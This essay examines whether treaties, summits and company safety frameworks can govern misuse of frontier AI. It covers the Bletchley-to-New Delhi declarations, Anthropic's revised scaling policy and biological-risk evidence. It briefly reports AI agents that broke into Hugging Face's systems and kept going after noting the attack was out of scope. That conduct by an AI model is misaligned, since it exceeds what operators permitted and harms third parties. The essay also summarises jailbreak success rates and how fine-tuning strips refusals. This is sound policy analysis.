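# Can international institutions govern the misuse of advanced AI?

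## What is left to govern when an AI system obeys its user?

The international governance of AI misuse consists of the treaties, declarations, United Nations work and summit promises through which states try to limit what people do with artificial intelligence. Its main concern is frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A small number of companies train these models, which can write software, search huge collections of text and advise on laboratory work. A model that works properly and obeys its user can still hurt people, because the user may want to break into a hospital's network or find out who has been criticising the government. This problem is different from the well-known fear that AI will escape human control. Whether anyone can stop such a user depends on law and politics, and part of that work falls to international institutions because software crosses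 borders easily.

### Obedience, misuse and loss of control

AI researchers use the word "alignment", in both a narrow and a broad sense, for the effort to make an AI system's behaviour match what people want. Paul Christiano, a researcher who champions the narrow sense, said in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) that a system is "intent aligned" if it is "trying to do what we want it to do". This definition covers only motive, so an intent-aligned assistant can still misunderstand an instruction or carry it out badly. In the following pages, "obedient AI" means an AI system that is both intent aligned and competent, and so reliably does what its user or operator intends, whether or not the aim is good.

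In the broad sense, alignment also depends on whether the user's aim is good. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, runs automated tests for misaligned behaviour and counts "cooperation with misuse" as one form of it, alongside deception. A model that helps a fraudster write convincing letters is therefore aligned with its user in Christiano's sense but misaligned in Anthropic's. People who disagree about whether alignment would make AI safe sometimes differ only in which definition they use.

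Misuse is harm that a person, company or state causes on purpose with an AI system that works as asked. In 2025, for example, spies used an AI system to do most of the work of an espionage campaign. Loss of control is harm from an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which classed the break-in as a "misalignment incident". One agent had noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" and carried on. If an OpenAI employee had ordered the same attack, it would have been misuse, even though the damage to Hugging Face could have been identical.

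The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment, makes the same distinction. It lists cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. According to a summary from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), the report's remaining category is systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market, which can arise without malicious use or a malfunction.

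### The division-of-labour argument

A narrow definition of alignment invites a division of labour. Engineers make AI systems obedient, and legislators, courts and treaty bodies decide what people may do with them, much as they do with cars or chemicals. The usual defence of the split is practical: building a system that tries to do the right thing and working out which thing is right are different problems, they call for different methods, and a single name for both muddles the work on each. Written out as premises, the argument runs:

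1. Unless researchers learn to make AI systems obedient, capable systems may do catastrophic harm that nobody intended.
2. Deciding which aims people may pursue with an obedient system is a separate problem, and a political one, over which alignment researchers have no special authority.
3. Progress on obedience does not make that political problem much worse.
4. *Institutions able to govern use exist, or will exist in time.*
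5. So alignment researchers may work on obedience alone.

Premise 4 is the one that alignment research cannot make true. "In time" matters as much as "able" because the institutions have to be working before obedient systems capable of grave harm reach people who would use them to cause it. The premise is easy to overlook, since a definition of alignment can be clear without mentioning it. Christiano's narrow definition does not commit anyone to the conclusion, since someone can find it useful and still think misuse is the more urgent problem.

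Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) directly challenge Premise 3 in *Misalignment or misuse?*. They discuss AGI, a hypothetical AI superior to humans at virtually every kind of intellectual work. They argue that a misaligned AGI might take power from humanity, while an aligned one would give enormous power to whoever directs it. Alignment makes that person's plans workable, because a would-be dictator cannot carry out a plan of many steps with a system that stops following it partway through.

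Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung ask whose goals an AI system is supposed to share. If the system serves one group and gives no weight to anyone else, members of that group can use it against everyone outside. They concede that the group could include every being whose interests count morally, which would leave no one outside to be harmed. In principle, then, alignment need not increase misuse. In practice, such a broad group is hard to maintain, because anyone with enough access to a model can train it further to serve a smaller one. The developers of constitutional AI, a method that trains a model against written principles, acknowledged in 2022 that their technique also makes it easier to train "pernicious systems".

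Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential alignment techniques probably raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they admit this is speculative. They add that the same tradeoff might exist for present systems, with both risks less severe. If they are even roughly right, success in alignment research gives institutions more to do and makes the argument depend more on premise 4.

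The critics also rely on premise 4. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung place much of their hope in governance through outside risk assessments before release, liability for harm, and identity checks on customers. They argue that these measures can reduce the risk of takeover or misuse without increasing the other, unlike much technical work. But they decline to predict whether international coordination will happen. Großmann, who thinks that researchers can neither properly define alignment nor guarantee it, also wants technical work to complement political and institutional measures, not replace them. The disagreement is therefore over what alignment researchers should do in the meantime. Neither paper shows that capable institutions will emerge.

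### Can the model simply refuse?

One objection is that companies already train models to refuse harmful requests, so perhaps preventing misuse does not have to wait for institutions. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. The aim is a model that is helpful and honest but also harmless, which means it withholds some things even from a user who wants them. Developers then add classifiers, separate programs that inspect requests and answers and block some of them.

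These defences work up to a point. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in a November update, reported that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts, though models were becoming more resistant. In June 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two new models described breaking their cybersecurity safeguards as extremely difficult, though not impossible. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but it also drew on outside testers, and refusals may not remain as easy to bypass as they were.

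Refusal is a weaker safeguard in open-weight models. The developer of such a model has published its weights, the trained parameters that determine its output, so anyone with the hardware can run it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a small amount of further training can undo a model's habit of refusing, so users who can retrain a model don't have to trick it. The November 2025 update put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so a refusal that only the best closed models enforce may delay misuse by only months.

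Even if refusal worked perfectly, someone would still have to decide what the model refuses. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that the methods which stop a model from giving bomb-making instructions can also stop it from discussing a massacre. Their main example is China, whose internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that a model must decline to answer. About half concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Private owners can also control a model's answers. *Position* describes how Elon Musk had his company's model Grok adjusted after it gave answers he disliked. Ball and Hackemann want researchers to admit that these methods serve whoever decides what a model refuses, though they do not want alignment research to stop.

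Anthropic's June 2026 release shows the same power in a benign form. The company offered one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has classifiers for high-risk requests in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights with relevant safeguards lifted, and goes to a small number of vetted partners. Anthropic decided which requests were too dangerous for the public and which partners to trust. These may well have been good choices, but the holder of the weights still decided how the model could be used.

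A model that refuses a user's request on the developer's instructions is still obeying the developer. Such refusals help a great deal against a criminal with a paid account, but hardly at all when the dangerous user is the developer, a government that can give the developer orders, or anyone who has the model's weights. A very capable system could conceivably resist misuse by anyone, including its makers. But few customers want an assistant that overrules them, and many safety researchers want humans to be able to correct AI systems, which also leaves those systems open to being redirected toward misuse.

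### How strong is the evidence of dangerous misuse?

The strength of the evidence for AI misuse depends heavily on the harm. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a November survey, rates the evidence for AI-assisted cyberattacks and fraud as strong, with many incidents and rapid growth. For catastrophic risks, it finds little real-world exposure and relies mainly on capability tests and expert opinion. Biological weapons are among these poorly documented risks. Two sets of tests from 2026 provide firmer evidence than opinion, but their results appear at first to conflict.

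*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to have the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and 76 to have the internet only. The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks, which four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) achieved.

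That null result is weaker than it looks. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few participants succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 (somewhat worse with AI) to 2.62. The models ran without safety classifiers, so these filters cannot explain the small effect. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. The trial is good evidence against a dramatic boost to novices from mid-2025 models, but Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case.

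Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5 uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon of that kind. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, though it says full confidence is difficult. It judges that the model falls short of CB-2, but says this is much less clear than for earlier models and thinks that without safeguards Mythos 5 can significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic reached the same verdict on both thresholds for its successor, Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

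The strongest sign of CB-2 capability came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using AI models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists beat all three with plant disease specialists. Graders thought the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. In a separate trial, however, five teams drew up catastrophic scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic also did not test the biological designs in a laboratory.

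The two results are compatible because they answer different questions. Hong and colleagues measured whether novices with 2025 models could carry out hands-on laboratory work, while Anthropic mostly measured whether trained people with a 2026 model could produce better plans. Expertise may also explain some of the difference. Hong and colleagues suggest, as one hypothesis among several, that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer, and in Anthropic's chemistry tests, users who already knew more gained more from the model. The results are harder to reconcile on CB-1, which concerns people fairly similar to the trial's undergraduates. Anthropic is taking a precaution there with a newer model, but its evidence includes no comparable laboratory trial. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would test Anthropic's judgment.

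The better-supported worry is about skilled, well-funded teams, some of which work for states. A refusal policy would not constrain a state that obtained the unprotected model, and Anthropic says a determined, highly capable state could have a significant chance of doing so, for instance by stealing the weights.

### What a limit on use requires

To limit a use of AI, a body needs a rule that covers the use, jurisdiction (legal authority) over the user, a way to detect breaches, a way to attribute them to whoever was responsible, and a sanction that can make the user stop or deter them from continuing. These five requirements make up the enforcement test. Institutions can share the tasks, but a missing one is a serious gap. Without detection, for example, a rule mainly restrains people who would have complied anyway.

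A criminal gang might use a model hosted by a company in one country to break into hospital computers in another. This is already a crime in most places, and the company may be able to spot the gang's requests and close its account. Enforcing the law is harder, because the police investigating the attack may have no authority over either the company or the gang.

In the surveillance case, a government uses an obedient model on its own citizens' messages to find its opponents. This user also writes the domestic rules and commands the police. Unless the country's courts are independent, any limit has to come from other states, which may have no authority over what the government does at home.

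In the weapons case, a state laboratory runs a model on its own computers to help develop a biological weapon. A treaty already bans such weapons, but no outside company sees the prompts, and work on a pathogen can look much like work on a vaccine.

States can address such cases through international instruments that differ in how much they require. A declaration is a public statement of shared aims that creates no legal duty by itself. A treaty is a written agreement that legally binds the states that join it. Ratification is the formal act by which a state accepts the duties of a treaty it has signed, and until then the state is usually free to stay out. A binding decision is an order that states must follow because they have already accepted, by treaty, the authority of the body that issues it.

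## What did the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits commit anyone to?

The first two AI summits took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024. Their main texts are all voluntary public promises by states or companies, which no court or other body can enforce. These promises can still matter if the states and companies keep them, or if legislators later turn them into law.

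| Text | Date | Who agreed to it | China's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1–2 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed |
| Bletchley statement on safety testing | 2 November 2023 | 10 countries, the EU and AI companies | Did not join |
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Did not sign |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Joined the talks but did not sign |
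| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies at first, later 20 | The company Zhipu AI signed |

### The verbs of the Bletchley Declaration

In the UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories, including China and the United States, attribute substantial risks to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They are most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they accept that the harm could be catastrophic, whether deliberate or unintentional.

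Treaties usually express duties with the word "shall", which the declaration never uses. Its strongest verb is "resolve", which appears four times. The signatories resolve to work together, intensify their cooperation, support a network of scientific research and continue a global dialogue. They come closest to promising action when they resolve to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, but each government can decide for itself what is appropriate. They also plan risk-based policies at home, while recognising that national approaches may differ.

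The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration only "encourage" "all relevant actors" to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing harmful capabilities, in particular to prevent misuse. A government that did nothing about misuse would not be breaking the declaration.

The broadest agreement on AI risk was very loose, and a stricter text might have lost some of its 28 countries. On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group recognised the importance of bringing governments and AI developers together, in a UK government paper called *Safety Testing* (2023). The group included only ten countries, along with the EU and companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. China was not part of it, but nothing shows that China refused because of the wording, and the hosts may have invited fewer countries.

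### What leaders and ministers agreed in Seoul

The states produced two main texts in Seoul, and the Australian government republished both in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders' Seoul Declaration does not mention misuse. In it, the leaders support national AI safety institutes and "note" the promises that companies had made at the same summit. In an annex, they propose linking the institutes in a network.

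The Ministerial Statement is longer and more specific. Ministers recognised that a frontier model could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help non-state actors develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight. They also accepted a role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models in their own jurisdictions.

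Neither quoted phrase covers governments, because a state laboratory is not a non-state actor and a model that a government keeps for itself is neither commercially nor publicly available. For states, the ministers affirmed the importance of acting consistently with existing law, including international human rights law and the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, "in accordance with each state's obligations". This adds no new obligation.

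The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the point at which a model's risks become severe. In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), the UK government called this the first agreement among countries to develop shared risk thresholds. In their statement, however, the ministers expressed only "the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Companies had agreed to write their own thresholds.

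The UK government says China sent officials and company representatives to Seoul and joined the ministers' discussions, but China is not among the signatories. Neither are Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley. Mexico and New Zealand are new signatories.

### The companies' promise to stop

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments come closer to a rule than anything the states signed. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported that the 16 companies that made them included firms from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, setting out how it would handle severe risks from its most capable models. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which is in the AI policy archive AGORA, mainly sets out a procedure.

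Suppose a developer fears that its next model could help an amateur make a nerve agent. It has to assess that risk before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It must also have set a threshold at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable unless safeguards reduced it. The developer then explains which safeguards, such as changing how the model behaves or protecting its weights from thieves, will keep the risk below that threshold. If no safeguard is enough, the developer has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

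To support this procedure, the companies also promised to keep improving their methods, assign staff and resources to the work, and tell the public how they are doing it. They may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details, but they should share more with trusted parties such as their home governments.

The word "misuse" appears only in the step on assessing risk, under which companies should consider how well their safeguards reduce the risks from a model's "foreseeable use and misuse". The other steps still apply to misuse because it is one way a model can cause severe harm, and the UK government said at the time that the frameworks would examine misuse "by bad actors". But the commitments place duties only on developers. They do not prohibit any conduct by users or specify how a company should respond when it catches someone misusing its model.

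The developer judges its own work at almost every stage. It chooses the threshold, tests the model, and decides whether the safeguards work. Governments may have a say in the threshold "as appropriate". Under the commitments, it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but nobody outside the developer has the job of doing so.

### How many companies kept the promise?

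By early 2025, ten of the original 16 signatories had published a framework, according to METR's public list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had not. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, got a lower count by checking whether each company had fulfilled every part of the promise by the deadline of 10 February 2025. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reports in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that six had done so, four had complied in part and six had fallen short. The two counts are consistent because publishing a document did not guarantee a pass. Meta and xAI had both published frameworks, though xAI's was only a draft, and the Midas Project found both incomplete. Its highest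 grade was a B-, for Anthropic, and six companies got an F, according to *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a press release carried by the Journal of Cyber Policy.

METR notes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that Magic, MiniMax, 01.AI and Nvidia joined after the summit, bringing the total to 20 companies. A later version of METR's list has twelve frameworks, including Magic's and Nvidia's. Six signatories still had none, including all three Chinese ones: Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI.

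Publishing a framework is also weak evidence that a company follows it. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared several companies in *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025). For Anthropic and xAI, it relied on the companies' own survey answers, which reported that they had implemented most of their frameworks. OpenAI was still implementing its framework, and the institute could not tell whether Google DeepMind and Meta had implemented theirs.

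*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed review of the frameworks' content. The review scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 51%.

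These percentages should be read with some care. Stelling and colleagues work or worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies, and they took their criteria from an earlier framework by one of them. They scored what companies had written down, which may be better or worse than what the companies do. A young industry would also probably do badly against standards that aviation took decades to develop.

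Their findings about wording do not depend on the scores. Most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and it is often unclear who would make the final decision. Several measure their risks relative to competitors, so standards could slip across the industry without any company breaking its own policy. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

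A case from February 2026 shows why the wording matters. Google released an updated version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". When asked whether Google had published new evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* points out that no independent body can settle such disputes before a release. A company can therefore keep selling a model while disputing an outsider's claim that it broke its promise.

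### Anthropic gives up its pledge to pause

The promise to stop is the most important of the Seoul commitments, and in February 2026 Anthropic, the company with the best grades, abandoned its own version of it. Anthropic had published the first framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, tying levels of capability to sets of safeguards. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to have stronger protections. If it could not get them ready, it would pause development and release.

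Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic's own plans include keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, such as classifiers and access controls. Its recommendations include stronger measures, such as security good enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

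Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. Its working test for "highly capable" is whether the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can already make that argument, it will wait until it matches them. Neither promise applies in a close race where even one rival has poor safeguards, and such a race seems at least as likely as the situations where they do apply.

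Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also said that governments had moved slowly, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the safeguards it had planned for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited the research institute RAND, which calls its highest standard of model security "currently not possible".

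Anthropic had also found its thresholds hard to apply, because a rule to stop at a threshold is hard to follow when nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

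*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), written by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, is the fullest outside assessment. Their first reaction was negative. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also argue that a real pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and doubt that publishing a report that admits high risk, then releasing the model anyway, would have the same effect.

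They also point out that the old pledge was weaker than many people thought. A footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, likewise writes in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that Anthropic could always revise the policy, though it was easy to get the impression that the company had bound itself to it. According to Williams and Freund, the starting point has changed. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless, whereas now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead.

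Williams and Freund take a more favourable view in the end, because they prefer an honest policy to a pledge the company would not keep. They also welcome two additions. Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally, and a "roadmap" of safety goals. But Anthropic sets those goals and grades its own progress, and an outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory only when the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. Williams and Freund also think Anthropic should push harder for regulation, the obvious answer to a collective action problem. This last criticism seems right, because if no company can stop alone without falling behind, a promise to stop needs someone with authority over all of them.

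It is harder to say whether version 3.0 breaks the Seoul commitments. Anthropic now allows itself to go ahead when risk across the industry is high, arguing in part that its own models add little to that risk. This is hard to reconcile with a promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risk cannot be kept below a threshold. But the Seoul commitments let companies define thresholds by "other relevant risk factors", which could include what competitors are doing. They also let a company's approach "evolve" if the company publicly explains why, which Anthropic did.

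No government or summit body is responsible for deciding the matter. Williams and Freund last updated their analysis three weeks after the change, and they mention no response from the British or South Korean government or from any summit body. This is only weak evidence that none responded, since they were not writing about diplomacy, but the commitments did not require anyone to respond.

By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Future of Life Institute reviewers cited in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic still ranked first in the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), with an overall grade of C+. It is unclear whether the other three followed Anthropic's example or came under the same pressures. By July, Anthropic had also revised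 the policy four more times, and version 3.4 still has the appendix on competitors.

The frameworks have had more lasting effects elsewhere. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop better classifiers against chemical and biological misuse, and that laws in California, New York and the EU now require developers to publish similar frameworks. Legal duties are harder to drop than voluntary ones. The summits were only partly responsible for these effects, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted their policies before the Seoul meeting. But Seoul helped turn the practice of a few companies into something governments could expect of others.

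### The report that governments commissioned

Governments at Bletchley also commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads. An interim version appeared just before the Seoul summit, under the title *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. Its purpose, in the words of the UK government, is to give policymakers "a shared science-based understanding" of the risks of frontier AI and to keep that understanding up to date. (The United Nations has since set up a scientific panel of its own.)

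In Seoul, the leaders said they intended to use such assessments to guide and align their policies "where appropriate". This gives the report influence but no authority, so a government can accept every finding without changing its laws.

Governments can use the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report to learn which forms of malicious use to prepare for, and the November 2025 update to learn how often skilled attackers get past a model's safeguards. But the report reviews evidence about kinds of harm rather than investigating particular attacks, and it carries no power to demand a company's records.

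### Could any of this stop the hospital attack?

In the criminal case, where a gang turns a company's model on hospitals abroad, the summit texts fail the first step of the enforcement test because they contain no rule that applies to the gang. The closest they come is the company's promise to keep severe risks below a threshold, and the company decides whether an attack on a few hospitals counts as severe. Anthropic's version 3.0, for example, lists chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research as catastrophic risks, but not cyberattacks. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have thought cyberattacks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic did put cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so a company can guard against such attacks without a summit promise that clearly covers them.

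The texts also don't give anyone jurisdiction over the gang. The governments that signed them have only the police powers they already had, and the company can act only against its own customers.

Detection is the strongest part, because the company can see the gang's requests. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to assess foreseeable misuse and test their safeguards, which helps a little. They did not agree to warn the hospitals, or the police in the hospitals' country, if they notice an attack. They did agree to share information about how they carry out the commitments, but the only government mentioned as a recipient is the company's own.

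Attribution would also depend mostly on the company. Its records might link the requests to an account, but someone would still have to identify the people behind the account, and the summits set up no procedure for that.

The company can close the account, which might end this attack, but the gang can then open another under a false name, move to a less careful company or download an open-weight model. Under the summit texts, the company would risk bad publicity and a poor grade from a watchdog if it had ignored an obvious danger. Any fine or prison sentence would have to come from national law, and the country where the hospitals are would need help from abroad to impose one.

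## How did the summits' focus change in Paris and New Delhi?

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers hoped to bring proposals for shared risk thresholds to the next summit. These would have given governments a common limit on, for example, how much help AI could give someone making a chemical weapon. France hosted the next summit in Paris in February 2025, and India hosted another in New Delhi in February 2026. Both hosts focused instead on investment, jobs and wider access to AI, and neither summit's declaration mentions risk thresholds.

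### The four declarations compared

| Text | Date | Signatories | Notable absences | "Risk" | "Safety" | "Misuse" | "Security" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1–2 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | None known | 18 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | China | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | 10–11 February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, United Kingdom | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
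| New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | 19 February 2026, released on 21 February | 90 countries, the EU and IFAD, a UN fund for farming | Nigeria and Türkiye, which had signed at Bletchley | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The counts cover the body of each official text, excluding titles and lists of signatories. "Risk-based" counts as a use of "risk", but "cybersecurity" does not count as a use of "security". The only "security" in the Bletchley text refers to food security. The Seoul figures come from the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the Paris figures from a copy on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), and the New Delhi figures from the text and list of endorsers on the website of India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

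The New Delhi declaration does not use the words "risk" or "safety", as Anda Bologa noted in an article for CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations. It does not use "safe" either. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that went to an EU working party on 10 February, before the delegates arrived, also lacks these words and is almost identical to the final text. Its cover note calls it "revised", so someone may have cut the words from an earlier version, but the draft does not show who.

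Word counts are a crude measure. The Bletchley text is the longest of the four, but the difference in length is far too small to explain a fall from 18 uses of "risk" to none. The Seoul row understates what governments agreed there, because the ministers' separate statement dealt with severe risks in some detail. A declaration can also address a danger without using the word "risk", but the New Delhi text does not. Its paragraph on security recognises the importance of "security in AI systems", "industry-led voluntary measures" and policy that enables innovation, and it names no attacker, weapon or harm.

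### Paris, February 2025

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit. In *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli of CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes the new name as a move from safety to "action", meaning the adoption of AI. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the organisers divided the work into five streams: AI as a public good, the labour market, culture, global governance, and one that combined trust, safety and security.

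The largest announcements concerned money. President Emmanuel Macron said that France had secured more than €109 billion in investment over the next few years. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, presented InvestAI, which was to add €50 billion to the €150 billion pledged by more than 60 European companies and investors. On a smaller scale, the signatories of the Paris Statement launched a platform for public-interest AI and planned a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. The French Ministry for the Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) announced a separate coalition of 91 partners, including 37 technology companies, to reduce AI's environmental impact.

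The statement offers very little on dangerous models. Its signatories praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments companies made there. The only risks they promise to keep addressing are those "to information integrity", a category that covers disinformation but not hacking or weapons.

Safety discussions continued in Paris but lost their place on the programme. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, describes this bitterly in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British security think tank RUSI. Participants hurriedly organised their own sessions on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city, he writes, and the new International AI Safety Report was discussed in a back room. The opening speaker told delegates they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction.

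Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted the Bletchley process to continue, which explains his tone, but Caroli's account matches his on the main point. The safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul were due the day the summit opened, so it was the natural occasion to ask which companies had kept their promise. According to CSIS, none of the companies that had published a framework presented it at the summit, and they showed new products instead. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

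The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the statement. A British spokesperson said it did not offer "enough practical clarity on global governance" or deal properly with harder questions of national security. The American government gave no official explanation, according to *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, a paper from the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA. CSIS reports that Washington disliked the emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety and warned Europe against excessive regulation.

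According to RUSI, The Times of London reported during the summit that the United States wanted no reference to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final statement does not mention existential risk, but it discusses AI's energy use at some length and cites several UN texts.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India named its meeting the AI Impact Summit and organised it around seven themes, which it called chakras: skills, access for social empowerment, trustworthiness, energy efficiency, science, the sharing of AI resources, and economic growth. Abhishek Singh, a lead organiser, described three goals in Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* (2026). Countries would discuss how AI could empower people and promote innovation, India would present itself as the world's provider of AI services, and poorer countries would get better access to computing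 power, data and algorithms.

Singh insisted, with some justification, that the safety of frontier models was still on the agenda. Brazil and Japan chaired one of the seven working groups, called "Safe and Trusted AI", which was supposed to produce a shared collection of testing tools and a "global governance framework". The declaration includes the collection, as the Trusted AI Commons, but not the framework, and the heading uses "Secure" instead of the "Safe" in the group's name.

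Singh also said that the conversation had "moved on from Bletchley Park", partly because "the worst has not come true". The worst had indeed not happened by February 2026, but that was a poor reason to relax. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Transformer noted that only a week before its article, Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their newest models.

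The New Delhi declaration commits the countries that endorsed it to almost nothing, and it uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Governments "resolved" to do four things at Bletchley, but here they mostly "take note of" or "recognize" projects that others can choose to join.

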